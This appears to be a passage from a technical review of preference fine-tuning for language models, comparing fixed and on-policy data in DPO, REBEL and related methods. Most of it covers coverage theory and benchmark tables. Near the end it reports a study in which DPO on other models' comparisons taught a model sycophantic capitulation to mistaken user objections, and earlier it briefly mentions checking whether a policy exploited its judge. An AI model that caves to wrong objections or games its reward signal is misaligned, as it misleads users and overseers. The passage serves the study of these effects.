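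More data cannot reduce the total error below a floor set by the reward model's error. In the theorem, this floor is the average deviation of r̃ from the true reward on responses from the best policy π⋆, divided by β. When β = 0.1, an average error of 0.05 in reward becomes an error of 0.5 in log-probability. Because the average is over responses from π⋆, a reward model can be very accurate on old pairs and still leave a large floor. Online DPO has the same problem if the reward model supplies its labels, but noise in the labels may hide it for longer.

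### When the reward compounds

As with online DPO, replacing π_ref with the latest policy in each round makes preferences compound. REBEL, a distillation method introduced in 2024, works this way. An exact update multiplies the latest policy by exp(r̃/β) and rescales it, so K rounds give

π_K(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(K · r̃(x, y)/β).

This is the policy that a single round would produce with β/K in place of β. As K grows, the policy collapses onto the response with the highest score. This would maximize expected reward if r̃ were correct, but the policy would lose the variety that the KL penalty is meant to preserve. Each round also amplifies any error in r̃.

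In an earlier example, π_ref produced a bad response once in 10,000 attempts, and the reward model scored it one point above everything else. With β = 1, one REBEL round raises the response's probability to only about 0.03%. The probability reaches 1.5% after five rounds and 69% after ten, the same as after a single round with β = 0.1.

Kim and colleagues give two remedies. One is to keep π_ref as the reference in every round. The other keeps the latest policy π_k as the reference but subtracts the reward that earlier rounds have already taught it:

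r̂_k = r̃ − β_c · log(π_k/π_ref).

If β_c equals β and the first round is exact, the subtraction leaves every response to a prompt with the same value. The next round has no reward differences to fit, so the policy doesn't change. With a smaller β_c, the policy can still change somewhat.

They compared REBEL with this calibrated version on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using prompts from UltraFeedback and scoring the responses with an existing reward model, ArmoRM. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0. The model scored 32.0% before training.

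| Round | REBEL | Calibrated version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.8% | 39.0% |
| 2 | 43.0% | 42.2% |
| 3 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| 4 | 43.6% | 43.9% |
| 5 | 42.9% | 44.1% |

The pattern matches the prediction, but the decline after round three is less than a point, well within the variation between random seeds that Xie and colleagues reported. REBEL's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was as high after round five as at any earlier point, so nothing like a full collapse occurred. The result is also hard to compare with the formula because of REBEL's settings for β, which were 0.000001 in the first round, 0.0001 in the second and 0.01 from then on. With exact updates, the first round alone would have made the policy extremely concentrated, and the later rounds would have added very little. The learning rate and the number of training steps must therefore have largely determined how far the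 policy actually moved.

### Testing the labeller on current responses

Reward models usually come with an accuracy score, the share of held-out pairs that they rank correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) warns that this score can mislead if the pairs come from other models, because the reward model scores only the current policy's responses while the policy trains. The paper therefore measures accuracy on the initial policy's responses as well as on off-policy pairs.

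*RewardBench 2* (2025) shows that a reward model's benchmark accuracy may predict little about the performance of the policy trained with it. Among eight strong reward models that the paper classes as on-policy, benchmark scores range from 55.5 to 68.5, but the policies trained with them by PPO score only between 59.5 and 60.7. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score produced the best of these policies.

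Razin and colleagues also prove that training can be slow even when the reward model ranks every pair correctly. If the model gives all likely responses nearly equal scores, the policy receives almost no training signal. Their lower bound on training time scales as the score variance to the power −1/3, so a variance a thousand times smaller makes the bound ten times larger. A test on current responses should therefore record how widely the scores vary as well as how often the ranking is right.

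*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) uses a judge's rewards to train Qwen3-1.7B on questions with known answers, so the rewards can be checked against the answer key for all 25,600 responses in a run. Given one correct and one incorrect response, the judge would score the correct one higher about 96% of the time. Its average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 training steps, with no sign that the policy had learned to exploit the judge.

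Open-ended writing has no known correct answers to check labels against. *RLAnything* (2026) tests reward models on trajectories sampled from a policy that carries out computer tasks. It checks predictions of final success against the actual outcome, and judgements of individual steps against the majority vote of a stronger model. Using the vote extends the test to cases without a known answer, but the stronger model may also be wrong about unfamiliar behaviour.

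The alternative is a small sample of human comparisons. If a reward model agrees with people on about 75% of pairs, around 300 random pairs are enough to estimate that figure to within five percentage points, far fewer than the 2,000 or so that Gao and colleagues' proxies needed to learn much. The source of the pairs matters more than their number. In the earlier example, where the bad response has a probability of one in 10,000, 300 pairs from π_ref would have only a 6% chance of including it. Once the policy writes it 69% of the time, about 130 of 300 new pairs from the policy would compare it with something else, and people would disagree with the reward model on most of them.

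## Experiments comparing fixed and on-policy data

In 2024, several groups trained the same model once on a fixed dataset and once on comparisons of its own current responses. The on-policy version usually performed better, but it often also had a different labeller or far more labels. Theoretical work attributes the on-policy advantage to better coverage, but only some of these experiments can test that explanation.

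### Online feedback from a language model

Guo and colleagues used two sizes of Google's PaLM 2. In the online arm, the smaller model was the policy and the larger one labelled its responses. The offline arm trained the same small model on existing datasets of human preferences. The study compared the two arms using DPO on summarization and two dialogue tasks, and also using IPO and SLiC on summarization. SLiC's loss drops to zero once the preferred response leads by a set margin. Three people scored the responses from 1 to 5 and picked the best.

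| Task and method | Online wins | Tie | Offline wins | Average score, online and offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization, DPO | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% | 3.95 and 3.46 |
| Helpfulness, DPO | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% | 4.08 and 3.44 |
| Harmlessness, DPO | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% | 4.41 and 3.57 |
| Summarization, IPO | 64.8% | 31.5% | 3.7% | 3.84 and 2.93 |
| Summarization, SLiC | 71.4% | 27.0% | 1.6% | 3.85 and 3.23 |

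The percentages in the first row match 58 wins, 26 ties and 7 losses out of 91, so the samples may have been small. A split of 58 to 7 would still be very unlikely by chance.

The two arms differ in who labelled the responses as well as where the responses came from. People labelled the offline pairs and a language model labelled the online ones. The labeller's preferences can have a large effect. When Guo and colleagues told the labelling model to prefer shorter responses, the policy's average response length fell from about 120 to about 40.

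The number of labels also differs. With 128 pairs per step, the online policy had learned from about 512,000 new labels by step 4,000, after which it did better than the offline policy on summarization. The offline policy's win rate had dropped sharply at around step 3,500. If its dataset contained about as many comparisons as the 93,000 that Song and colleagues used for this task, it was then on its fifth pass through the same pairs. (This collapse does not explain the table, because the human raters saw the best version of each model.)

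Raters also compared summaries from four methods at once. They preferred online DPO 58% of the time, offline DPO 7%, RLHF 6% and RLAIF (RLHF with preferences from a language model) 3%. The remaining 26% were ties. RLHF and RLAIF also train the policy on its own samples, so sampling from the current policy cannot by itself account for online DPO's lead over them. They differ from online DPO in their algorithm and in using a reward model, whose training data may not resemble the current policy's responses.

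Guo and colleagues distinguish two mismatches in offline training. The model that wrote the dataset may differ from the initial policy, and the policy then moves away from its starting point as it trains. They report evidence that the mismatch exists, but their experiment does not vary its size while holding the labeller fixed, so the benefit of better coverage is inferred from the win rates.

### Five explanations for the gap

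Tang and colleagues removed the difference in labellers by training an 11-billion-parameter preference model to stand in for people and using it to relabel four public datasets. The offline arm trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on these pairs with IPO. In the online arm, a preference model of the same size as the policy first learned from the same pairs, then labelled new pairs that the policy wrote during training. Both arms can overoptimize, so a comparison at a single moment could favour whichever arm was near its peak. To avoid this, they compared win rates at equal KL divergence from the starting model. They searched over learning rates, penalty strengths and training lengths for the offline arm, but used one fixed setting for the online arm. Online training still gave better results at most KL levels and reached a higher peak on all four datasets. The difference was largest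 for summarization and helpfulness.

They then tested five possible explanations.

| Explanation | Test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Online data cover more responses | Train offline on every pair from an online run, in random order | Little improvement with IPO, except on Chat Arena |
| The responses in the fixed dataset are poor | Train offline on pairs from the final online policies | Only slightly better than the starting model |
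| Preference models judge pairs more accurately than policies do | Compare accuracy on pairs with the quality of the policy's own writing | Preference models are more accurate, but a policy's accuracy does not predict its win rate |
| Losses that compare two responses work badly offline | Train only on the winner of each pair | The gap remains on two of three datasets |
| The policy is too small | Increase it to 3 billion and 11 billion parameters | The gap shrinks slowly but does not disappear |

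The coverage test is especially well controlled. An online run produces 32 labelled pairs at each of 4,000 steps, or 128,000 in total. Training offline on these pairs in their original order repeats the online run almost exactly, because the policy receives the same updates. Shuffling the pairs changes only their order. With IPO, training on the shuffled pairs was little better than training on the original dataset, so Tang and colleagues concluded that coverage alone could not explain the gap.

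Tang and colleagues' other results are more consistent with the coverage explanation. On Chat Arena, a dataset of conversations from a public site for comparing chatbots, the shuffled run came much closer to the online run, even with IPO. When they trained only on winning responses, shuffled and online data gave nearly the same results. Larger policies also narrowed the gap between the two runs on two of three datasets. The hypothesis as they posed it therefore failed for small policies with IPO on most of the data, but it remains plausible for other losses and larger models.

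In the hypothesis tested by the shuffle experiment, "coverage" means a more diverse set of responses. The shuffle makes that set identical in both runs, but the experiment does not measure coverage in the theoretical sense, as a density ratio or a coefficient. The theorems about coverage also assume that training finds the exact minimum of its loss, in which case the order of the pairs would make no difference. The result therefore shows that something the theory leaves out matters in practice, but not that a policy can do well with poor coverage.

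### Why excellent responses can make a poor dataset

The failure of the second explanation is more surprising. The final online policies, which had very high win rates, generated the new pairs, and the 11-billion-parameter model itself labelled them. Yet a policy that started from the original model and trained on these pairs for 20,000 steps remained far worse than the policies that generated them.

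A small example suggests why. Suppose the starting model writes a bad response B 99.8% of the time and two good responses, G₁ and G₂, 0.1% of the time each. The final online policy writes only G₁ and G₂, so its pairs compare G₁ with G₂ but never include B. If each response has its own score, another policy trained on these pairs can fit every comparison and still write B nearly all the time.

The dataset in this example covers the final policy perfectly but contains no evidence about the difference between that policy and the starting model. Zhan and colleagues' pairwise coefficient captures this when the starting model is the baseline, because no pair can reveal an error in the reward gap between B and the good responses. The example also shares the structure of Song and colleagues' counterexample, in which the DPO loss leaves the probability of an unseen response undetermined. Tang and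 colleagues suspect a related cause, since theory often assumes that the data source can produce every response.

The result also conflicts with a simple reading of the coverage improvement principle. In Kim and colleagues' theorem, each round finds the policy that fits the newest batch, whatever policy training starts from. A batch from a nearly optimal policy should then be more useful than one from the original model. This requires the reward to depend on shared features, and those features to vary enough among the good responses to reveal what is wrong with the bad ones. Tang and colleagues' experiment suggests that at least one of the theorem's assumptions failed for their models and data.

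They tried two more datasets to find out what would help. One paired responses from the starting model with responses from an online policy after 800 steps. The other paired responses from online policies after 800 and 4,000 steps. Both contrast a weaker policy with a stronger one, but the dataset with the starting model's responses gave better results. In the example above, this is like including comparisons between B and a good response.

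The original dataset was also a strong baseline. Tang and colleagues had first trained their model on both the winning and the losing responses in it, so the starting policy already produced similar responses. Their offline arm therefore started with little of the mismatch that Guo and colleagues describe, and most of the gap probably developed as the policy moved away from the data.

### Judging responses and writing them

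Offline training did teach policies to tell preferred responses from rejected ones, which is what its loss is designed to do. Tang and colleagues tested this by using each policy as a classifier that picks whichever response has gained more probability relative to the starting model. On the fixed dataset, the offline policies were 60% to 70% accurate. The online policies stayed just below 50%, although they wrote better responses.

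A policy can become better at identifying the preferred response in a pair even as both responses become less likely, provided the rejected one's probability falls more. The probability of the dataset's preferred responses fell in every run, and it fell most in the offline runs, so offline training was not simply teaching the policy to imitate those responses. In online training, the policy generates different pairs as it improves, so there is less pressure on it to become accurate on any fixed set.

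None of the policies ranked pairs of its own samples significantly better than chance, even after online training. A policy at the optimum of its objective would rank them correctly, because its probabilities would reflect their rewards. These policies were therefore probably far from the optimum that the theory describes, which is another reason to be careful when applying the theory's guarantees to them.

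### When good responses are already likely

In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) deliberately varied coverage. They examined how likely the best responses are under π_ref and how closely the comparison data resemble responses sampled from π_ref.

Their simplest test used sequences of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100. The reward was known exactly, so reward model errors could not affect the results. In one version the best tokens were rare under π_ref, and in the other they were among the most common. The policy was repeatedly trained to imitate the best of its own samples. For the same total number of samples, small, frequent batches worked better than large ones in both versions, because the policy trained less on outdated samples. The benefit was much smaller when the best tokens were already common under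 π_ref.

They then trained language models with rewards based only on response length, so the true reward was easy to calculate, although the policies trained against a reward model learned from comparisons. In the Min Length setting, the ideal response was as short as possible, but π_ref rarely produced such short responses. In Mode Length, the ideal length was close to the dataset average of 203. Skew Length also rewarded short responses, but 95% of its comparison data came from artificially shortened text that was unlike π_ref's usual output.

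| Task | Are the best responses likely under π_ref? | Do the comparisons resemble π_ref's responses? | Effect of fresher samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min Length | No | Yes | Faster learning and higher true reward |
| Mode Length | Yes | Yes | Very little |
| Skew Length | No | No | A larger advantage than in Min Length |

DPO also did better with pairs sampled from the current policy than with a fixed dataset in Min Length and Skew Length. In Mode Length, all the methods performed similarly, including one that only trains on the preferred responses. A fixed dataset and an ordinary supervised loss can therefore be enough when good responses are already common.

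These results support the coverage explanation more directly than a simple comparison of online and offline training does. Tajwar and colleagues propose numerical measures for both conditions, but their experiments mainly compare settings that differ by design. They do not test the fourth combination, in which good responses are likely under π_ref but the comparison data are quite different from π_ref's own responses. This could happen when a strong chat model is trained on a public dataset of responses from weaker models.

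The evidence is also less direct for ordinary language tasks. On AlpacaFarm, a benchmark that uses simulated human preferences, a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model did better with fresher samples. The test did not vary how likely good responses were under the starting model. Tajwar and colleagues argue that good responses were probably unlikely, because people tend to prefer longer responses than those in typical training data, but they infer this from earlier work on length bias.

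In Tajwar and colleagues' fixed-data experiments, DPO lowered the probability of both preferred and rejected responses with the Pythia model on AlpacaFarm. With the larger Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, it raised the probability of preferred responses and lowered that of rejected ones. They attribute the difference partly to model size and partly to the pairs, since UltraFeedback often compares answers from models of different ability, such as GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. This is consistent with Razin and colleagues' finding that displacement, a fall in the preferred response's probability, is more likely when the two responses are similar. Fixed pairs can thus give a useful training signal when the responses differ clearly, even if the policy generated neither of them.

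### More recent tests

Kim and colleagues (2026) revisited the comparison with newer models. For summarization, they used a Pythia policy with 1.4 billion parameters and a larger reward model as the labeller. In each of the on-policy arm's five rounds, the current policy wrote two new summaries per post. The offline arm made five passes over the pairs from the first round. Both arms therefore began with the same data from the same model, which removes the initial mismatch. On average over five runs, the on-policy arm kept improving, while the offline arm levelled off early and got worse after its first pass.

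For general chat, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct in the same set-up as in their REBEL experiment. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Training | Length-corrected | Uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 31.4% |
| DPO on fixed data, three passes | 41.3% | 41.2% |
| On-policy DPO, round 1 | 39.8% | 37.6% |
| On-policy DPO, round 2 | 43.2% | 41.0% |
| On-policy DPO, round 3 | 45.4% | 43.5% |

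On-policy DPO is still slightly behind on the uncorrected measure after two rounds, but it finishes about two points ahead on that measure and four points ahead on the corrected one. Kim and colleagues do not report how much results vary between runs for this table, and a new random seed alone could produce differences of this size, as Xie and colleagues warned. The steady rise over three rounds is more convincing than the final difference.

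In the same experiment, the gap between on-policy and fixed data was larger for methods that fit the reward model's scores. On-policy preference distillation reached 44.0% on the corrected measure after three rounds, compared with 36.5% after three passes over fixed data. REBEL reached 42.9% after five on-policy rounds, but five passes over fixed data brought it to 33.9%, less than two points above the untrained model.

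However, fixed-data DPO scored higher than the final policy from on-policy training on three of six academic benchmarks, including TruthfulQA (57.2% against 55.5%), which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. It scored lower on the other three, by less than a point each.

These experiments report no coverage coefficient or density ratio. They show the improvement that coverage theory predicts, but it could also have other causes.

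### New labels or new samples?

The most obvious alternative cause is the number of labels, because the on-policy arm had more of them in both experiments. In the summarization test, the on-policy arm received five batches of labels and the offline arm received one. The chat test compares three rounds of new pairs with three passes over fixed ones. Kim and colleagues do not state which model wrote the fixed pairs for the chat test.

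More labels would probably help even if every response came from π_ref, just as more comparisons improved Gao and colleagues' reward models. In theory, five times as many labels from a fixed source would reduce the error by about 55%.

A third arm would separate the effect of on-policy sampling from the effect of extra labels. It would collect a new batch every round, with as many labels as the on-policy arm, but sample all the responses from π_ref. In the earlier five-round calculation for online DPO, such an arm still ended with about eight times the error of the on-policy arm. Kim and colleagues' summarization test has no such arm, so it cannot show how much of the difference comes from the extra labels.

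Three other experiments suggest that the source and timing of the samples matter apart from the number of labels. Over three rounds of training, Shi and colleagues found that pairs from the current policy gave win rates about five points higher than pairs from π_ref. Tang and colleagues' shuffled run used the same labels as their online run but, with IPO, still did much worse on most datasets. In Tajwar and colleagues' tests of batch size, each sample contributed to only one update, so policies trained on fresher and older samples had learned from equally many samples after the same number of steps.

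Part of the benefit of on-policy data may not require new labels. In Song and colleagues' experiments, HyPO used unlabelled samples from the current policy to improve summaries.

The cost of giving fixed and on-policy training the same number of labels depends on the labeller. A reward model can label another 60,000 pairs cheaply, so a developer who uses one may only care whether repeated sampling improves the result. If people label the pairs, three rounds cost about three times as much as one, so the fair comparison is with a fixed dataset three times as large.

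### How often to sample again

Fully on-policy training requires new responses after every update, which is slow. Tang and colleagues tested how strict this requirement is by shuffling the online data to different degrees. A small amount of shuffling made no difference, but beyond some point the results worsened sharply. A policy can therefore learn from samples that are slightly out of date.

Tajwar and colleagues found that out-of-date samples became a problem sooner when they trained with PPO in Min Length. Each update used 64 samples. When the policy generated 64 at a time, every update used fresh samples, whereas a batch of 256 supplied four updates. Policies trained with the larger batches learned more slowly, even though the oldest samples were only three updates out of date. In Mode Length, the same delay made little difference.

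PPO performed about as well with eight updates on each sample as with one, probably because it limits the influence of samples that the current policy has become much more or less likely to generate. Best-of-N training, which imitates the highest-scoring samples without this limit, improved when it used each sample twice but got worse with heavy reuse. Tajwar and colleagues suggest that imitating old samples too much pulls the policy back towards the version that generated them.

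Kim and colleagues trained for much longer before sampling new responses. If a round covered all of the roughly 60,000 prompts in UltraFeedback, then with a batch size of 128 they updated the chat policy about 470 times between samplings. The policy still improved in every round, but their learning rate was low, and the number of updates matters less than how far the policy moves. A policy that changes slowly can train on the same responses for longer before its density ratios relative to the model that generated them become large.

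## When comparisons from other models help or harm

On-policy data did better in most of these experiments, but some models learn more from other models' responses. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, trained five models for two rounds of DPO on prompts from UltraFeedback. In each round, the pairs came either from the dataset, where various other models had written the responses, or from the model being trained. PairRM labelled both kinds of pair, whereas Guo and colleagues used different labellers for the two arms. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, in per cent.

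| Model | Before | Dataset | Own | Dataset, then dataset | Dataset, then own | Own, then dataset | Own, then own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 | 27.8 | 40.6 | 36.4 | 44.5 |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 | 23.8 | 33.3 | 22.2 | 19.2 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 6.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.4 | 7.2 | 4.9 | 9.3 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 5.8 |
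| Pythia-6.9B | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.2 |

In the first round, Llama-3 gained three times as much from its own responses as from the dataset. Training on its own responses gave Zephyr less than half the gain it got from the dataset, and made Phi-2 slightly worse. Most of the differences for the three weakest models are smaller than the three or four points that a new random seed can produce, so Zephyr is the main evidence against a simple on-policy rule. Zephyr reached 33.3% when it trained on the dataset first and on its own responses second, but 22.2% in the reverse order.

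### An early stage and a later one

Sun and colleagues suggest that a model goes through two stages of preference learning. In the first, which they call preference injection, it has learned little about what the labeller likes and needs varied responses to train on. In the second, preference fine-tuning, it needs good responses.

They tested this on Zephyr with a third set of pairs, written by Llama-3-8B-Instruct. These responses were better on average than UltraFeedback's but less varied. Training on them first raised Zephyr's win rate by only 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 for UltraFeedback. After a round on UltraFeedback, however, training on Llama-3's responses added 8.6 points, while more UltraFeedback added only 3.0. Training on Zephyr's own responses at that point added 12.5. Those responses were probably no better than Llama-3's, since Zephyr then had a lower win rate than Llama-3,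 so quality alone does not explain their advantage.

The stages would be circular if the only way to recognize one were to see which data work. The paper therefore gives a procedure for finding the boundary in advance. For each prompt, take two responses from the current model and two from the dataset, and let the labeller compare each of the first two with each of the others. If the model's own responses win more than half of these comparisons, it is in the later stage and should train on its own responses. (The paper's description of the resulting score gives the share won by the dataset instead, but only the model's own share agrees with the algorithm and the results.)

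Llama-3 began with a share of 0.62, Zephyr with 0.40 and Phi-2 with 0.23. After a round on the dataset, Zephyr's share rose to 0.66. The procedure picked the better data in 14 of the 15 choices in the table, though nine of these involve the three weakest models, where the differences are mostly small. It failed for Zephyr after a round on its own responses, when the share was 0.58 but the dataset still gave the larger gain. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the lower quality of Zephyr's responses, which won only 46% of comparisons on a length-corrected measure. PairRM may have been favouring longer responses.

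They also repeated the experiment with the SLiC loss on three of the models. The procedure usually worked too, but Llama-3 fell from 28.9% to 12.7% when trained on its own responses after a round on the dataset, although its share had been 0.66.

Coverage theory accounts for part of this pattern. Online DPO makes little progress until its batches contain some good responses, and a weak model may rarely write any. UltraFeedback includes answers from GPT-4, so its pairs can give such a model good responses that it would hardly ever sample. Once training has made good responses more likely, the model's own samples become informative, which fits Zephyr's results. The theory also fits the poor early results with Llama-3's responses, if coverage means variation in features. A model can learn little about what separates a decent answer from a bad one when all the answers in its pairs are decent,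 as in Tang and colleagues' experiment with pairs from their best policies.

However, the theory would not have predicted which model needs which data, because nobody measured a coverage coefficient for any of them, and the boundary procedure doesn't measure one either. A source that always wrote the same excellent response would win every comparison, but a model would learn nothing from its pairs. Tajwar and colleagues also found an on-policy advantage where good responses were rare under π_ref but common in the fixed data. Their reward depended only on length, which varies even among a poor model's samples, so rarity alone doesn't determine which data to use.

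### Mixing the two sources

*SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) tested whether the better source of responses depends on the task. It compared DPO on UltraFeedback's responses with DPO on responses sampled once from the starting model, which it counts as on-policy. A reward model labelled both sets, and each run used the same number of pairs. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training on the model's own responses gave a higher AlpacaEval win rate on mathematics (by 5.7 points) and coding (by 7.0), while training on UltraFeedback's gave a higher win rate on creative writing (by 2.9) and personal recommendations (by 3.3). Answer length did not explain the difference. AlpacaEval has only 805 questions, so each category is small, and the two differences of about three points could easily be due to chance.

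One plausible reason is that several attempts at a mathematics problem often include a right and a wrong answer in the same style, so comparing them isolates the mistake. Attempts at a story may differ much less in ways readers care about.

They address this by drawing half the pairs from each source. The table compares this approach with HyPO, Song and colleagues' method, which adds a KL penalty on the model's own unlabelled samples.

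| Starting model and dataset | Dataset only | Own only | HyPO | Half and half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu-3-8B-SFT, UltraFeedback | 14.2% | 15.2% | 18.1% | 20.6% |
| Tülu-3-8B-SFT, HelpSteer2 | 14.7% | 15.3% | 18.2% | 21.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, UltraFeedback | 27.9% | 27.3% | 27.9% | 29.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, HelpSteer2 | 24.8% | 25.1% | 27.2% | 29.1% |

The mixture scores highest in every row. The paper reports an average gain of 6.03 points over a single source, but that figure matches only the two Tülu rows. For Llama-3.1, the average gain is about 3 points.

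Density ratios give a simple reason to mix. If half the responses come from source μ₁ and half from μ₂, then for every response

π / (½μ₁ + ½μ₂) ≤ 2 · min(π/μ₁, π/μ₂).

If a policy produces a response 100 times as often as one source and 3 times as often as the other, its ratio to the mixture is about 5.8. Mixing is safe when it isn't known in advance which source is better, because it at most doubles the ratio to the better one. But the mixture can only beat both sources if each covers something the other lacks, as the results by task suggest.

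Sampling more varied responses from one model did not give the same benefit as adding comparisons from other models. Raising the sampling temperature from 1 to 3, which makes a model's choices more random, lowered the win rate from 26.9% to 26.2%. Asking the model for deliberately different answers lowered it to 21.4%. The more varied responses were also worse. In contrast, keeping only the 40% of UltraFeedback pairs with the highest rewards improved the mixture further.

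Li and Khashabi got their best results with an equal split, but a much smaller share of the model's own responses can also help. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, a 10% share raised the AlpacaEval score from 34.5% to 39.4% when the preferred responses were good, though the TruthfulQA score fell by about two points. A 20% share did no better on AlpacaEval. With poor preferred responses, a 10% share raised the AlpacaEval score only from 25.8% to 27.7%.

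### Good winners or large differences

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* claims that the quality of the preferred response matters far more than that of the rejected one. The experiments started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT and used a reward model to rank five responses to each prompt. When the rejected response was always the worst of the five, improving the preferred one raised the AlpacaEval score from 25.8% to 36.5% on UltraFeedback. When the preferred response was always the best, the score stayed between 33.6% and 36.5% whichever response was rejected. In another test, improving the preferred responses while keeping the quality gap fixed added 7 to 9 points, whereas widening the gap with the same preferred responses added about 1.

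The paper concludes that the winners limit what DPO can achieve. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) found a way past that limit in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They trained the same starting model on pairs in which one small model wrote every winner and a smaller model from the same family wrote every loser. No judge evaluated the responses. The table gives averages over 11 benchmarks.

| Training data for Tülu-3-8B-SFT | Average of the model that wrote the winners | Average after training |
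|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3 preference data | Several models, some with 70 billion parameters or more | 63.0 |

The contrast is sharper on AlpacaEval, where Qwen 2.5 3B scores 17.8% but the model trained on its responses scored 36.1%. Simple imitation cannot explain this difference. In another experiment, supervised training on the winning responses from weaker models lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average score from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5.

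The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Geng and colleagues also found that the winners' quality matters when it is well below that of the model being trained, but that improving it above that level brings little. The poorest winners in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* may have been below that level. The benefit of a wider quality gap between winners and losers also levelled off once winners scored about 0.55 points higher on a five-point scale.

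Some pairs did harm even though their winners were excellent. Training a model to prefer responses from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model over those from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter one lowered its average score. The probabilities of both responses fell during training, and Geng and colleagues suspect that this hurts most when even the loser is much better than what the model being trained writes. Training then suppresses behaviour that the model ought to learn.

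### How a difference can transfer

Suppose one model, π_w, writes every winner and another, π_l, writes every loser. Given two responses a and b, the probability that a is the winner is

π_w(a)π_l(b) / (π_w(a)π_l(b) + π_w(b)π_l(a)) = σ(log(π_w(a)/π_l(a)) − log(π_w(b)/π_l(b))).

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with reward log(π_w/π_l). With unlimited data, the result of DPO is therefore, as *What Matters in Data for DPO?* shows,

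π_DPO ∝ π_ref · (π_w/π_l)^(1/β).

The two models affect how DPO changes a response's probability only through the ratio of how often they generate it. If both rarely generate a good response but the stronger model does so three times as often, DPO raises that response's probability. At β = 0.1, DPO multiplies the probability by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, before normalization.

Geng and colleagues analyse a simpler case, in which the student and its two teachers are linear classifiers. Each is a vector with accuracy 1 − θ/180°, where θ is its angle to the true vector. Let the true vector be (1, 0, 0) and the student (0.8, 0.6, 0), which is 80% accurate. The teachers are (0.5, 0, 0.87) and (0.2, 0, 0.98), with accuracies of 67% and 56%. A student that copied the stronger teacher completely would drop to 67%. But subtracting the weaker teacher from the stronger cancels most of their shared error,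 leaving (0.3, 0, −0.11). Adding this to the student gives (1.1, 0.6, −0.11), which is 84% accurate.

The method would fail if the stronger teacher also had more of the student's error, here the second coordinate. Geng and colleagues prove that this is unlikely for most pairs of teachers when the space has many dimensions, if training stops at the right time. But their theorem uses a simplified loss, and real models from the same family may share errors with the student.

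These weak pairs should be nearly useless if coverage is measured by density ratios, because an 8-billion-parameter model words its answers differently from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the ratio becomes enormous over a few hundred tokens. Training worked anyway, so the density coefficient was far too pessimistic. Feature-based coverage fits better, because pairs from two models of different ability differ in exactly the direction the student should move.

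That kind of coverage also has limits, as an experiment by Geng and colleagues shows. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to prefer responses with three bold section headings to responses with two. The model averaged 5.9 headings before training and 81.1 afterwards, when it turned nearly every word into a heading. If the number of headings is the only feature, the squared difference within each pair is 1 and the policy has moved by 75, so the linear coverage coefficient is 75. The pairs covered the direction of this change well, but they differed by only one heading, so a small error in the learned value of a heading becomes 75 times larger for this policy.

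(The result also conflicts with a theorem in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, which states that DPO leaves the probability of a response unchanged if the response is not in the data. That cannot hold for a network whose responses share parameters.)

### What else the difference carries

The ratio π_w/π_l includes every habit that distinguishes the two writers, whether or not it has to do with quality. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, work out how easily a single habit gives the label away. If the writer of the winners shows it with probability p_w and the writer of the losers with probability p_l, a classifier that sees nothing else picks the winner with accuracy

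½ + ½ · |p_w − p_l|.

If the winning model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the losing model in 30%, the winner can be guessed from bullet points alone 75% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models does not lower this rate. When the answers come from many models, each model wins some comparisons and loses others, so its habits predict the winner less well, though they remain predictive if stronger models share them.

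Curci and colleagues regenerated the responses in a preference dataset for OLMo 2 1B, a small open model. The original responses, which came from many models and were judged by a language model, raised its average on four benchmarks by 4.8 points. Data from single pairs of models lowered it by 0.1 points on average. The original set had both a judge and responses from more models, but adding more response-generating models without a judge recovered part of the lost gain for most of the models they tested. It is unclear why single pairs worked so much better for Geng and colleagues, though most of the models in the newer study are smaller or older, and the prompts differ too.

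Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found that a model can also pick up a harmful habit from comparisons between other models' responses. During DPO, the rate at which the open model Olmo 3 7B gave up a correct answer when the user objected rose from 12% to 32%. Half of its preference pairs ranked Qwen3-32B's responses above those of Qwen3-0.6B, and the larger model gives in 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. Training on these pairs alone produced a rate of 35%, while swapping the preferred and rejected responses reduced it to 0.6%.

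Only 4% of the data were conversations with more than one turn, and Blank and colleagues found none in which a model gave in to a mistaken objection. The behaviour thus transferred to a situation that the data did not cover. Across 15 pairs of writers, the logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' rates of this behaviour explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate, in line with the formula for π_DPO. A developer would not have found the problem by reading the pairs one by one.

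### Safety data

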